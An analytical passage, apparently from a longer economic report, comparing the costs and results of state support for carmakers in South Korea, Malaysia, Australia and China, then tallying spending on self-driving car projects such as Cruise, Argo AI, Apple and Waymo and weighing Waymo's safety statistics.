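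The same complexity makes the industry hard to enter. Suppose a car plant has fixed costs of $400 million a year and spends another $12,000 on materials and labour for each car. Each car then costs $14,000 to make if the plant builds 200,000 a year, but $20,000 if it builds 50,000. Athukorala puts the minimum efficient output of a single plant at about 200,000 cars a year, which is more than many countries buy in total. Suppliers need scale too, and buyers hesitate to trust a new brand with one of their largest purchases.

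A big home market is not enough to build a successful car industry. In *The Pitfalls of Protectionism* (2024), the IMF economists Cherif and Hasanov write that India failed to build one behind trade barriers in the 1950s and 1960s because officials micromanaged the firms and gave them poor incentives. They think pressure to export separates successful industrial policy from the failures. Exporting also lets firms reach an efficient scale even if their home market is small.

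The four programmes below differ in how much of that pressure the carmakers faced.

| Country | Main support | Known cost | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Closed home market, cheap credit, pressure to export | Mostly hidden in car prices and loans | 1960s to late 1980s | Hyundai became a global carmaker |
| Malaysia | Tariffs, tax breaks, state capital | Mostly hidden in car prices | From 1983 | Proton sold 49.9% of itself to Geely in 2017 |
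| Australia | Tariffs, later mostly subsidies | A$30 billion in 1997–2012 | Until 2017 | All three carmakers stopped production |
| China (electric vehicles) | Purchase subsidies, tax exemption, battery rules | About $231 billion in 2009–2023 | From 2009 | Strong exporters, with far too many factories |

### Hyundai

Hyundai set up its car company in 1967 and began by assembling the Ford Cortina under licence. The South Korean government kept out almost all imported cars until 1987, and in the early 1970s it told the country's carmakers to develop their own models. Hyundai hired a former British Leyland executive to run the project, paid an Italian studio to design the body, and licensed the engine and gearbox from Mitsubishi. It began producing the car, the Pony, in 1975 and exporting it in 1976.

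Hyundai built factories for more cars than Koreans would buy, so it had to sell abroad. It often charged foreigners less than Koreans, and high prices at home helped to cover the cost, so Korean drivers paid for much of the programme.

Hyundai entered the United States in 1986 with a small car, the Excel, and sold about 169,000 in the first year. Buyers soon found the cars unreliable, and annual sales had fallen to around 90,000 by 1998. Hyundai responded by improving quality and offering a ten-year warranty on the engine and gearbox. It would have had much less reason to do either in a closed market, where its customers would have had few alternatives.

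In a presentation on industrial policy, Cherif and Hasanov (2024) credit Hyundai's success to exporting from the start, high research spending, competition between several Korean conglomerates, and generous state support with strict accountability. Hyundai did not produce an engine of its own until 1991, more than twenty years after it assembled its first Ford Cortina.

It is debatable how strictly Korea held its carmakers to account. The Edge Weekly, a Malaysian business newspaper, cites research that credits Korea's success to the government's willingness to let carmakers of any size fail if they exported poorly. But the government also protected Hyundai from domestic competition by barring Kia from making passenger cars from 1981 to 1987. Debt was the immediate cause of Kia's collapse in 1997, and Hyundai bought the company the following year after creditors had written off much of what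 Kia owed. Still, Kia's owners lost their company, and so did Daewoo's a few years later.

### Proton

Malaysia's national carmaker, Proton, also got its technology from Mitsubishi. The government founded the company in 1983 with RM150 million of capital, according to ERIA (2021), a research institute for South-East and East Asia. A state holding company put in 70% and two Mitsubishi companies the rest. Mitsubishi also owned a minority stake in Hyundai, but Hyundai's managers ran their own company and bought know-how from several foreign firms. Proton depended far more on Mitsubishi, which took over its management in 1988.

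Tariffs on finished cars ranged from 80% to 150%, with the highest rates on the engine sizes that Proton made. Rivals that assembled cars in Malaysia from imported kits paid a 40% duty on the kits, but Proton did not. Officials also pressed other carmakers to avoid models that would compete with Proton's. Ford and Mazda eventually closed their Malaysian operations.

The Carnegie Endowment (2012) reports an effective rate of protection of 57% for the Malaysian car industry. This rate measures how much protection raises a producer's value added, which is the price of its product minus the cost of parts and materials. Suppose a car would sell for $10,000 on the world market and contains $7,000 of parts, so the carmaker's value added is $3,000. Effective protection of 57% would raise that to $4,710.

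At first, protection gave Proton most of the market. The market shares below are from Athukorala, except the last, which is from ISEAS (2017), a research institute in Singapore. The government founded Perodua, a second national carmaker, in 1993 with the Japanese firm Daihatsu.

| Year | Proton's share of sales | Perodua's share |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 12% | – |
| 1990 | 64% | – |
| 1995 | 63% | 18% |
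| 2000 | 63% | 29% |
| 2005 | 40% | 35% |
| 2008 | 29% | 43% |
| 2012 | 23% | 30% |
| 2016 | 14% | not given |

(A government statement carried by Malaysiakini puts Proton's peak at 74%, in 1993.)

In 2000, Proton had 63% of the Malaysian market, but this was only about 179,000 cars, spread over several models and below the efficient output of a single plant. Proton nevertheless built a second factory with capacity for another 250,000 cars a year. It opened in 2004, and by 2006 Proton's annual sales had fallen to about 116,000.

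Only exports could have filled these factories, but the original contract committed Mitsubishi to help build a car for the domestic market. When recession hit in 1985, Prime Minister Mahathir Mohamad suddenly ordered Proton to export. Mitsubishi had little reason to help, since Proton's cars would compete with its own. A plan to sell 100,000 cars in the United States in 1988 failed when the importer could not get the car approved there. Proton did better in Britain, where it sold more than 10,000 cars a year by the late 1990s, but sales there fell to 960 in 2009. By the early 2000s, exports made up less than 10% of Proton's sales.

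Proton also charged less abroad than at home, with some models costing 50% more in Malaysia, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Hyundai had used high prices at home to pay for exports too, but it sold enough abroad to bring down its costs. For illustration, if protection added RM10,000 to the price of each of the 179,000 Protons sold in 2000, buyers would have paid an extra RM1.8 billion that year, twelve times the company's founding capital.

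The state repeatedly rescued Proton, so the company had a soft budget constraint. The national pension fund and Petronas, the state oil company, supplied capital on easy terms. In 2004 the government's investment fund, Khazanah, bought Mitsubishi's stake. Talks with Volkswagen then failed because, according to press reports, Proton would not let a foreign company take a large stake or a major management role. Many of Proton's suppliers belonged to Malay businesspeople who supported the ruling party, so closing or selling Proton would have hurt the party politically.

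In 2012 Khazanah sold its stake in Proton to DRB-Hicom, a Malaysian conglomerate, for little more than half of net asset value per share. The Carnegie Endowment reports that foreign bidders had offered more. Proton kept losing money, and the government approved another soft loan, which accounts put at RM1.25–1.5 billion, on condition that the company find a foreign partner. In 2017 the Chinese carmaker Geely bought 49.9% of Proton for RM460 million, according to the Malaysian think tank IDEAS. At that price, all of Proton's shares were worth about RM920 million, less than the last loan.

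Geely brought modern designs, and Proton's market share has since recovered, helped by popular SUVs. But ISEAS (2024) concludes that Proton still needs to export on a significant scale. Proton's first electric car, launched in December 2024, cost at least RM105,800, more than twice the price of Malaysia's bestselling petrol car, according to Fulcrum's *Will Proton’s Electric Vehicle Spur New Local Supply Chains*.

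Thailand is an example of what Malaysia might have done instead. In the 1960s and 1970s both countries used tariffs and local-content rules to attract foreign assembly plants. From the mid-1980s Thailand encouraged foreign companies to use it as an export base and did not create a national brand. The two countries made similar numbers of vehicles in the early 1990s, but by 2012 Malaysia made only a third as many as Thailand. Thailand had a larger home market, so Malaysia's national car policy may not explain the whole gap. Thailand is still good evidence that a country can have a large car industry without owning a carmaker.

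### Australia's foreign-owned plants

Australia's last carmakers (Ford, Toyota and General Motors' Holden) were all foreign-owned. The government cut the tariff on imported cars from 45% in 1988 to 5% in 2010 and introduced subsidies to help the industry adjust. Each subsidy package had an end date, but the government extended or replaced every one.

The Productivity Commission, the Australian government's independent economic adviser, put total support for the car industry at A$30 billion between 1997 and 2012, at 2011–12 prices. In 2011–12 the industry's effective rate of assistance was 9.4%, compared with 3.8% for the rest of manufacturing and 0.3% for mining, according to the commission's *Australia’s Automotive Manufacturing Industry* (2014).

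Australia's car plants were too small to compete. Analysts thought a competitive plant needed to make at least 200,000–300,000 cars a year. In 2012 Toyota made just over 100,000, Holden just over 80,000 and Ford fewer than 40,000. Their combined output was about enough for one such plant. High wages and a strong Australian dollar added to their costs. Ford closed its plants in 2016, and Toyota and Holden closed theirs in 2017.

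Two very different figures for the cost per job were in circulation. In 2008 the Productivity Commission estimated that support came to A$23,500 a year for each worker in the industry. Crikey (2013), an Australian news site, put the figure at about A$18,000 after the 2010 tariff cut. But the Commission also estimated that each job "saved" cost around A$300,000 a year. The larger figure counts only the jobs that would disappear without support. If support costs A$23,500 per worker and ending it would eliminate 8% of the jobs, the cost per job saved is:

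**A$23,500 ÷ 0.08 ≈ A$294,000**

The industry's lobby group, the FCAI, objected that the Commission's figure assumed a 7% fall in employment, when ending support could eliminate every job. If so, the cost per job saved would be only A$23,500. The Commission had acknowledged that its model left out economies of scale, so it could not capture how a small loss of sales could force a whole plant to close. Once all three companies had left, the lobby's warning looked more realistic than the model. But the companies decided to leave while the subsidies were still running, so the support did not save the jobs for long.

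The industry also commissioned a study, which found that about A$500 million a year in government funding made the Australian economy A$21.5 billion larger, according to WardsAuto's *Study Pegs Cost to Australian Economy of Auto Manufacturing Exit*. The A$500 million excludes what tariffs cost car buyers. The same study projected that the end of car manufacturing would reduce GDP by only A$7.3 billion by 2018, about a third of the A$21.5 billion.

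The Commission's 2014 inquiry rejected claims of this kind because they leave out what workers and capital would do elsewhere. It also found that the industry's spillovers were too small to justify special help, and that decades of transitional support had "forestalled, but not prevented" the closures. It expected up to 40,000 people to lose their jobs and about two-thirds of them to find work within a year, some of it part-time or worse paid. The remaining third could face severe hardship, and many of them lived in places where unemployment was already high.

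### Why China chose electric vehicles

China had spent years trying to catch up in petrol cars, largely by requiring foreign carmakers to form joint ventures with Chinese firms. Catching up was easier in electric cars, because decades of experience with engines and gearboxes no longer mattered much. Mazzocco (2023) stressed in testimony to a US congressional commission that China's support coincided with rapid improvements in batteries, while many established carmakers still dismissed the technology.

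The programme began in 2009 with public fleets. With help from the central government, pilot cities bought electric buses, taxis and official cars, which gave manufacturers orders before private buyers were interested. Rebates for private buyers followed in 2010, and an exemption from the 10% purchase tax in 2014. By the end of 2017 Shenzhen had replaced its whole fleet of more than 16,000 buses with electric ones.

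Other measures cost the government little. Shanghai limits the number of cars by auctioning licence plates, often for around RMB90,000, but for years it gave free plates to buyers of electric cars. Carmakers also had to earn credits by making electric vehicles or buy credits from firms that did.

The rebates were easy to abuse. In 2016 the finance ministry found that five companies had claimed about RMB1 billion for vehicles they had not built or that did not qualify. The government later tied rebates to range and battery performance, which made it harder to collect them for poor vehicles.

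### How much China spent

The best-known estimate of Chinese government support for electric vehicles is $230.9 billion between 2009 and 2023, from Scott Kennedy's *The Chinese EV Dilemma* (Center for Strategic and International Studies, 2024). This is less than a third of what four American technology companies expected to spend on capital projects in 2026 alone, although the estimate leaves out the carmakers' own investment.

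The total includes rebates for buyers, the purchase tax exemption, charging points, research programmes and government purchases of electric vehicles. The rebates and the tax exemption account for most of it. Kennedy had to estimate the exemption, and the Chinese tax authority has published much lower figures for 2022 and 2023.

| Period | CSIS estimate | With the official tax figure |
|---|---|---|
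| 2009–2017, average per year | $6.7 billion | – |
| 2018–2021, average per year | about $20 billion | – |
| 2022 | $45.8 billion | $28.6 billion |
| 2023 | $45.3 billion | $22.9 billion |

Kennedy prefers his own method because the official figures cover only two years and are unexplained. But his calculation assumes that a passenger car costs RMB250,000 on average. His figures imply sales of about 9.4 million vehicles in 2023, so the official exemption of RMB121.8 billion works out at about RMB13,000 per vehicle. At a tax rate of 10%, that implies an average price of only RMB130,000. Many Chinese electric cars are small and cheap, and the tax does not apply to exported cars, so the official figures are probably closer to the truth for the two years they cover.

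Kennedy's $231 billion estimate is a rough guide. It probably overstates one item, but it also leaves out local rebates, cheap land, electricity and loans, local governments' investments and support for battery makers. Kennedy thinks these could together rival the amount he counted. CATL, the largest battery maker, reported $809 million of government subsidies in 2023, up from $77 million in 2018.

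China's support per vehicle fell from $13,860 in 2018 to just under $4,800 in 2023, or to about $2,400 using the official tax figure. It also fell from more than 40% of sales in the early years to 11.4%. Support should decline like this in an infant-industry programme. But total spending grew because sales rose faster than support per vehicle fell. The central government ended its rebate in 2023 and halved the tax exemption in January 2026, so a buyer of an RMB130,000 car now saves RMB6,500 instead of RMB13,000.

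### Batteries and learning by doing

The battery is the most expensive part of an electric car, and its cost has fallen by more than 90% in a decade. In *Drive Down the Cost*, Barwick, Kwon and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much of the fall came from learning by doing. They used data on the sales, prices and battery suppliers of electric cars in 13 countries from 2013 to 2020, and inferred battery costs from car prices. They then compared firms that suddenly gained production experience because of a policy change with firms that did not.

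A study summarised in *It's Not Just Subsidies*, from Stanford's SCCEI, found that a battery supplier's costs fell by 9.2% each time its total past output doubled. At that rate, a battery that costs $10,000 at first costs about $6,200 after five doublings. According to the summary, learning from production experience accounted for 42% of the fall in costs over the period, industry-wide technical progress for 34%, and larger factories, cheaper materials and changes in battery chemistry for the rest.

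Subsidies and learning reinforced each other. A subsidy increases car sales, which gives battery makers more experience. That experience lowers prices and increases sales further. The study's results imply the following sales across the 13 countries in 2013–2020.

| | Electric vehicles sold |
|---|---|
| No subsidies and no learning | 3.0 million |
| Subsidies only | 3.8 million |
| Learning only | 5.8 million |
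| Subsidies and learning | 9.0 million |

Subsidies added 3.2 million sales, but would have added 0.8 million without learning. Barwick and colleagues also found that most of the gains from learning went to carmakers, drivers and others rather than to battery makers, which strengthens the case for public money.

China also used the subsidies to favour its own battery makers. From 2016 a car qualified only if its battery came from an approved domestic supplier, which excluded Japanese and Korean firms that were then more efficient. Chinese buyers paid more, and Chinese carmakers were worse off at first. The rule cost Europe, Japan, South Korea, the United States and Canada an estimated $7.6 billion in welfare. But it gave CATL and BYD, a company that makes both batteries and cars, experience when they had the most to learn. According to the battery study, the same rule would have harmed China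 on balance if the government had introduced it five years later.

China kept about 93% of the gains from its purchase subsidies, because Chinese drivers bought few imported cars and Chinese cars used few imported batteries. The EU kept only 26% of the gains from its subsidies. If a country without a domestic battery industry copied China's subsidies, most of the benefit would probably go abroad.

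Competition between carmakers also mattered. Xing, Liu and Zhang argue that neither state support nor the market alone explains China's success. Any domestic carmaker with a qualifying vehicle could benefit from the rebates if it won customers, whereas Proton's privileges were designed for one company. China also let Tesla build a wholly owned factory in Shanghai, which opened in 2019 and forced Chinese firms to compete at home with the leading electric carmaker.

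### Local governments and the price war

Chinese cities compete to attract industry, and many invested directly in carmakers. In 2020 the city of Hefei paid RMB5 billion for 17% of the main business of NIO, a carmaker that was running out of money. NIO recovered, and Hefei had sold most of its stake by 2022.

Hefei is famous because its investment worked. Byton, a start-up in Nanjing with state-owned investors, ran out of money before it could deliver a production car. Hozon, which makes cars under the Neta brand, had taken money from several local governments before it entered bankruptcy proceedings in 2025. Cities often invest through companies whose borrowing does not appear in the official budget, so losses can add to local debt without being recorded as spending on cars. CSIS left these investments out of its total. Hefei's profit is weak evidence of the return to Chinese cities as a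 group.

Local support also keeps too many firms in business. Each city gains from the jobs at its own factory, while the excess capacity lowers the prices carmakers everywhere can charge. Kennedy counted about 200 producers of electric vehicles in 2024, very few of them profitable. In 2023 China used less than 40% of its capacity to make battery cells, according to the International Energy Agency.

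This led to a price war that began in earnest in 2023. BYD cut the prices of 22 models by up to 34% in May 2025, and the government began to criticise excessive competition. The following month, large carmakers promised to pay their suppliers within 60 days, because many had been paying late to conserve cash. Drivers benefit while prices stay low, but investors, suppliers and local taxpayers fund some of that benefit, and not all of them agreed to.

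China also exported about 7 million vehicles in 2025, of which about 2.6 million were electric or plug-in hybrid. Foreign buyers do not receive the Chinese rebate or tax exemption, so most of the money that CSIS counted made exports cheaper only indirectly, by helping firms gain experience and scale. Cheap land and loans lower the cost of every car, including exports.

Other governments responded with tariffs. The United States imposed a 100% tariff on Chinese electric cars in 2024, and the EU added duties of up to 35.3% to its normal 10%. Mexico raised its tariff on Chinese cars to 50% in January 2026. Canada, by contrast, agreed that month to cut its tariff from more than 100% to 6.1% for up to 49,000 Chinese electric cars a year. Tariffs reduce the return on factories China has already built and raise the price of electric cars for drivers in the countries that impose them.

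Kennedy criticises the programme, but he does not think China planned to dominate the world market. He blames a system in which support "typically extends too long" and reaches too many firms. He also thinks some Chinese carmakers and battery makers will last, because their products are good.

Carmakers' accounts do not include the benefit of cleaner air. Electric cars emit no exhaust fumes in crowded cities, although coal still supplies more than half of China's electricity. Suppose an electric car saves one tonne of carbon dioxide a year for 12 years, after counting emissions from power stations. If that were its only benefit, support of $4,800 per car would cost $400 per tonne saved, and support of $2,400 would cost $200 per tonne. Both would be expensive ways to cut emissions, so the case for the subsidies depends heavily on healthier air and cheaper batteries. The climate benefit will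 grow if China's electricity becomes cleaner.

### What the programmes displaced

The most direct estimate of displacement comes from Australia. In 2008 the Productivity Commission used a model of the whole economy to simulate cutting the car tariff from 10% to 5% and ending the main subsidy. In the model, car assembly shrank by 4.6% in the long run, while mining grew by 0.36% and services by 0.05%. The percentage gain in services is small because services are a far larger part of the economy than car assembly. Australians' economic welfare rose by about A$500 million a year in the simulation, and removing the tariff altogether raised the gain to almost A$1.5 billion.

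Peter Dixon, a specialist in such models, disputed the result in *Comments on the Productivity Commission's Modelling of the Economy-Wide Effects*. He argued that the A$500 million depended on a hidden assumption that gave the economy extra resources with no source. His corrected figure was A$66 million, and with assumptions he considered more realistic, cutting support made Australians slightly worse off. The Commission also found that the gains nearly disappeared if foreign buyers responded half as strongly to lower prices for Australian exports. By 2008 support was low enough that removing it would have had little effect on the rest of the economy. The effective rate of assistance had been almost ten times as high in the mid-1980s, when displacement was probably much greater.

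Lane found no fall in investment outside the industries that South Korea's government targeted, but the comparison does not isolate cars. Protecting Hyundai also took money from Korean car buyers, who had less to spend on everything else. When Proton started production in 1985, Malaysia was entering a recession, and many of Proton's workers might otherwise have been idle. But by the mid-1990s the country was short of labour, and Proton's engineers could have worked in the electronics factories that were driving Malaysia's exports.

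In China, much of the measured support was a transfer to car buyers. Suppose three people each receive $4,800 towards an electric car, and two of them would have bought one anyway. Each of those two gains $4,800 from taxpayers. The third switches from a petrol car only because of the subsidy, so the electric car must be worth up to $4,800 less to that buyer than it costs. If that shortfall averages $2,400, the state has paid out $14,400 but the economy has lost $2,400, before counting cleaner air or cheaper batteries.

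Building factories, by contrast, uses up steel, land and labour whether or not anybody buys the cars. Cheap credit can also draw these resources away from other firms. Kennedy cites a World Bank finding that Chinese car companies borrowed at about 2% in 2022, half the average rate for business loans. A factory that earns 3% a year looks profitable to a company borrowing at 2% but not at 4%, and another firm might have used the same money for something that earned 5%. China's unused battery and car factories are therefore a better sign of what the programme displaced than the $231 billion.

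## The decade of spending on self-driving cars

Governments funded much of the early research on self-driving cars, and private investors have paid for most of the work since.

### Prometheus and the desert races

From 1987 to 1995, European carmakers and universities worked on automated driving in the Prometheus programme. Governments put €749 million into it, according to the University of Portsmouth's *European EUREKA project*. Each country paid for its own part and could change direction on its own. In CAISOR's *Prometheus Project* (2005), a Swedish research group that worked on vehicle autonomy recalls that Sweden's directors switched to very short-term goals halfway through, after which the group largely withdrew.

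*The Prometheus project* (Billington, 2018) describes a 1,758 km journey that a heavily automated Mercedes S-Class completed in 1995. No carmaker then tried to sell a self-driving car. The research was more useful for driver assistance, such as cruise control that keeps a safe distance from the car ahead.

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, spent far less. In March 2004 it offered $1 million for the fastest vehicle to drive itself along a 142-mile desert route in under ten hours. Fifteen vehicles tried, and the best travelled about 7 miles. DARPA doubled the prize and held another race in October 2005. Five vehicles finished the 132-mile course, four of them within the time limit, and Stanford University's car won in just under seven hours. DARPA (2006) told Congress that the second race cost about $7.8 million plus the $2 million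 prize. DARPA offered another $3.5 million in prizes for a 2007 race on a simulated urban course, according to GPS World's *Driving for Dollars*.

These sums understate the resources used, because the teams had to fund themselves. The 43 semi-finalist teams of 2005 had more than 1,000 members. If each member contributed 500 hours, valued at $50 an hour, their time alone was worth $25 million, more than twice what DARPA spent.

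Companies later gained a great deal from the races without paying for them. Sebastian Thrun, who led the Stanford team, started Google's self-driving project in 2009. Former members of Carnegie Mellon University's teams later founded Argo AI and Aurora. Team DAD came twelfth in 2005, but its founder's company, Velodyne, turned the team's rotating laser sensor into a product that most of the 2007 finishers used.

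### Why the spending totals disagree

Three totals for later spending range from $16 billion to about $100 billion, mainly because they count different things.

| Total | Compiled from | Period | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost $80 billion | Public reports of more than 160 deals | August 2014 to June 2017 | Announced investments, partnerships and acquisitions |
| At least $16 billion | Estimates for 30 companies | Several years to early 2020 | Spending on developing fully self-driving cars |
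| About $100 billion | McKinsey data | From 2010 to about 2021 | Investment in companies that make self-driving technology, chips and driver-assistance parts |

Researchers at Brookings compiled the $80 billion total in 2017. They found few figures for research inside companies, so they thought true investment was significantly higher. But a deal's price is a poor measure of the resources it uses. When Intel agreed to buy Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, for about $15 billion in March 2017, the purchase occupied no additional engineers, and the money went to Mobileye's shareholders, who could invest it elsewhere.

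The $16 billion figure comes from The Information's *Money Pit* (2020). It is closer to an opportunity cost, because development spending pays for engineers, test cars and computers. Waymo, Cruise and Uber spent half of it. prog.world's *Companies spend $ 16 billion on drones to capture 8 trillion market* puts spending by Waymo and Cruise at about $3 billion each, which would leave about $2 billion for Uber.

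Bloomberg reported the $100 billion in 2022, citing the consultancy McKinsey. The Week later described it as spending by "auto and tech giants" from 2010 to 2021, but McKinsey's published data suggest otherwise. McKinsey's *Mobility's future* reports that investors had put $206 billion into self-driving technology and "smart mobility" since 2010. Ride-hailing companies such as Uber received $83 billion, more than 80% of the smart-mobility part, so self-driving technology received at least $102 billion. But $51 billion of that went to chip companies and $36 billion to makers of driver-assistance parts, which sell most of their products for ordinary cars. That leaves about $15–25 billion for everything else, close to The Information's total.

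Most of the money in McKinsey's data came from investment funds. Carmakers supplied only 7% of the total across all the mobility technologies McKinsey tracked, but that total excludes their heavy spending on their own research.

McKinsey's *The road ahead for mobility investment* puts total investment in "autonomous" technology at $231 billion by 2025. McKinsey had changed its categories by then, which may account for some of the increase.

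Beyond the $16 billion, Cruise spent about $7 billion more before it closed, and Waymo raised about $11 billion between 2020 and 2024. That brings a rough count of development spending to $34 billion by 2024. The count leaves out what Apple, Argo AI and the Chinese firms spent after 2020, so the true figure is higher, but probably well below $100 billion.

### Cruise, Argo AI, Uber and Apple

General Motors (GM) bought Cruise, a San Francisco start-up, in 2016. GM planned to launch a robotaxi service in 2019, while most rivals were aiming for 2020 or later, according to Fortune's *Who's Winning the Self-Driving Car Race* (2018). SoftBank's Vision Fund, whose largest backer was Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, promised Cruise $2.25 billion. GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, later forecast that Cruise's revenue would reach $1 billion by 2025 and $50 billion by 2030.

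In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco knocked a woman into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which ran over her and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise did not properly report the dragging to regulators. California suspended Cruise's permit, and the company halted service in every other city. According to Richter's *GM Shuts Down its Misbegotten Robotaxi Money-Pit*, GM was spending about $2 billion a year on Cruise and stopped in December 2024, after spending $10 billion in all.

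GM's shareholders bore most of the loss. Microsoft, a smaller investor, wrote off about $800 million. SoftBank made a profit because it had invested only $900 million by 2022, when GM bought its stake for $2.1 billion. GM dismissed about half of Cruise's remaining staff and moved many of the engineers to its own driver-assistance team. It now plans to sell a car in 2028 that lets drivers take their eyes off the road on motorways. The $10 billion therefore bought GM some useful technology, though far less than Barra had promised.

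Ford promised in 2016 to have a car without a steering wheel in commercial service by 2021. The next year it pledged $1 billion to Argo AI, a start-up in Pittsburgh. Volkswagen joined in 2020, contributing cash and a research unit that the companies valued at $2.6 billion in total. The two carmakers closed Argo in October 2022. Ford wrote off $2.7 billion and said that profitable self-driving cars were a long way off. Both carmakers hired some of Argo's roughly 2,000 staff, and its founders started a driverless truck company with money from SoftBank.

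Uber feared that a rival with driverless cars could undercut its service. In 2015 it hired about 40 people from Carnegie Mellon's robotics centre. By early 2019 it had spent more than $1 billion and built 250 self-driving vehicles, according to Transport Topics' *Uber’s Investment in Autonomous Tech Tops $1 Billion Since 2015*. In March 2018 one of its test cars killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Arizona. Uber cut its spending and in 2020 gave Aurora the unit and $400 million in return for a stake of about a quarter. Aurora began running driverless trucks in Texas in 2025.

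Uber now plans to spend more than $10 billion on self-driving cars, Greenfield reports in *Autonomous future back in focus as Waymo expands, Uber reinvests billions*. About $2.5 billion would buy stakes in other companies and $7.5 billion would pay for fleets, provided Uber's partners meet their targets. Uber is letting other firms take more of the technical risk this time, but it will lose money on the vehicles if too few passengers use them.

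Apple started its car project in 2014 and cancelled it in February 2024 without selling a car. The New York Times reported that Apple had spent more than $10 billion on the project. Apple moved many of the project's roughly 2,000 employees to AI work. Shareholders bore the loss, which was small for a company earning almost $100 billion a year.

GM took eight years to stop funding Cruise, and Apple took ten to abandon its car. Both were quicker than Malaysia, which was still lending to Proton more than thirty years after founding it, but neither reacted right away to bad news. GM might have waited even longer if a crash involving a Cruise car had not forced a decision.

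### Waymo and the Chinese firms

Google's self-driving car project became Waymo, a separate company under Alphabet, in 2016. Google had spent $1.1 billion on the project between 2009 and 2015, according to testimony in Waymo's lawsuit against Uber. *Research needs funding*, a magazine report copied by the Malaysian university UTM, quotes the testimony.

For years, an outsider would have struggled to tell Waymo from the self-driving projects that failed. It missed its early targets and lost money, but Alphabet kept funding it from advertising profits. If a ministry had funded a project this way, it would have looked like a soft budget constraint. The Information wrote in 2020 that only a few companies, chiefly Alphabet, Toyota and Apple, were rich enough to be sure of continuing. Apple gave up anyway, so money was not sufficient, but Waymo would probably not have survived without it.

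Waymo raised $16 billion in February 2026 at a valuation of $126 billion, according to *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026). It was then giving more than 400,000 rides a week in six metropolitan areas and planned to enter more than 20 additional cities that year. By late October it was operating in 15 cities in total. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) put weekly rides at more than half a million in November. *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) reports that Waymo had 4,000 vehicles in October and wanted 20,000 by the end of 2027.

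Waymo still loses a lot of money. Other Bets, the Alphabet division that includes it, had revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026 and an operating loss of $2.05 billion. Waymo provides half a million rides a week, or about 6.5 million a quarter, so if it caused only half of the loss, it lost almost $160 per ride. Much of that probably went to research and expansion rather than the rides themselves. In 2019 a consultant at Boston Consulting Group estimated that preparing for each new city would cost $300–400 million, excluding vehicles, according to Axios' *The autonomous vehicle cash grab*. At that price, another 15 cities would cost $4.5–6 billion.

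Waymo borrowed for the first time in October 2026, taking a $5 billion loan from investment firms including Pimco and Blackstone. It pays 5.25 percentage points above a benchmark rate (Dina, 2026, *‘Complement our equity financing with debt’*). If the benchmark is close to the Fed's policy rate, the interest would be roughly $450 million a year. The margin is below the 6.2-point average that Aldasoro and colleagues found on private loans to AI companies, so these lenders did not regard Waymo as unusually risky. In December, investors were discussing buying shares from Waymo's staff at a valuation of about $140 billion, according to CFi.CN's *Waymo估值升至1400亿美元 自动驾驶龙头获资本青睐* (2026) ("Waymo's valuation rises to $140 billion as investors favour the self-driving leader").

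In China, the search company Baidu has paid for its robotaxi service, Apollo Go, largely from its other businesses. The service gave 3.1 million driverless rides in the third quarter of 2025, or about 240,000 a week. Baidu says each of its newest robotaxis costs less than $30,000, which lowers the fare it needs to break even. Two start-ups, Pony.ai and WeRide, relied on venture investors and carmakers before listing in New York in 2024. That year Pony.ai lost about $275 million on revenue of $75 million. Its shareholders bore the loss, but Chinese cities have helped the industry by opening large areas to testing and paid service.

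### How far to trust the safety figures

Waymo says its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes over 271 million driverless miles than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82% (Slashdot, *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%*, 2026). In *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* ("Waymo says it avoided 841 injuries in 271 million miles"), Loupia (2026) reports a larger gap for crashes involving pedestrians and cyclists, but advises caution about the method.

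The two figures imply that human drivers would have had about 1,026 injury crashes, compared with about 185 for Waymo. Allowing for random variation in Waymo's crashes, the reduction is 79–85%. That range does not include the uncertainty in the estimate for human drivers, which is much larger.

Waymo has to report its crashes to the federal government, but human drivers often settle minor ones without calling the police. Researchers therefore add an estimate of unreported crashes to the human total, and a higher estimate makes Waymo look safer. They also have to compare Waymo with people driving on similar streets, not with a national average, because a driver in central San Francisco has more crashes per mile than one on a rural highway. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, notes that data on self-driving cars are much harder to sort through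 than data on human drivers.

The best check on Waymo's safety comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund. Over about 50 million miles, it found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68%, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) reports a weaker result in Austin. Insurance claims avoid some of the reporting problems because people have to file a claim to get compensation. In a 2024 study with Waymo, the insurer Swiss Re found 92% fewer injury claims against Waymo than against human drivers over 25 million miles.

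The evidence therefore supports a large reduction in injuries on the city streets that Waymo serves, but it is much weaker on deaths. At the American average of roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, one would expect only about three in 271 million miles, too few for a reliable comparison. Waymo also claims 95% fewer serious crashes, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026), but this figure is less certain than the 82% because serious crashes are rarer.

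Good results on city streets also don't establish that the cars are safe on freeways. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways after several had driven into construction zones. The department called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety", according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Waymo then stopped freeway rides throughout the United States, its second such pause of the year, but kept running on city streets, according to Dnistran's *Waymo Pulls Its Robotaxis Off All U.S. Highways After California Ban*.

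Waymo has also recalled its cars several times, usually to change their software. It issued one recall in December 2025 because some cars had driven past stopped school buses. By the end of November 2026 it had issued two more, one of which had no fix yet, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026). All the cars run much the same software, so one error can affect the whole fleet, whereas a careless human driver affects only one car. The shared software also lets Waymo correct an error across the fleet.

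Cruise's history is a reason not to rely on a company's own early statistics. In April 2023 it announced that, over their first million driverless miles, its cars had 54% fewer collisions than human drivers. Six months later it lost its permit. Waymo has 271 times as many miles and an independent study in its favour, but its record is not evidence that other companies' cars are safe.

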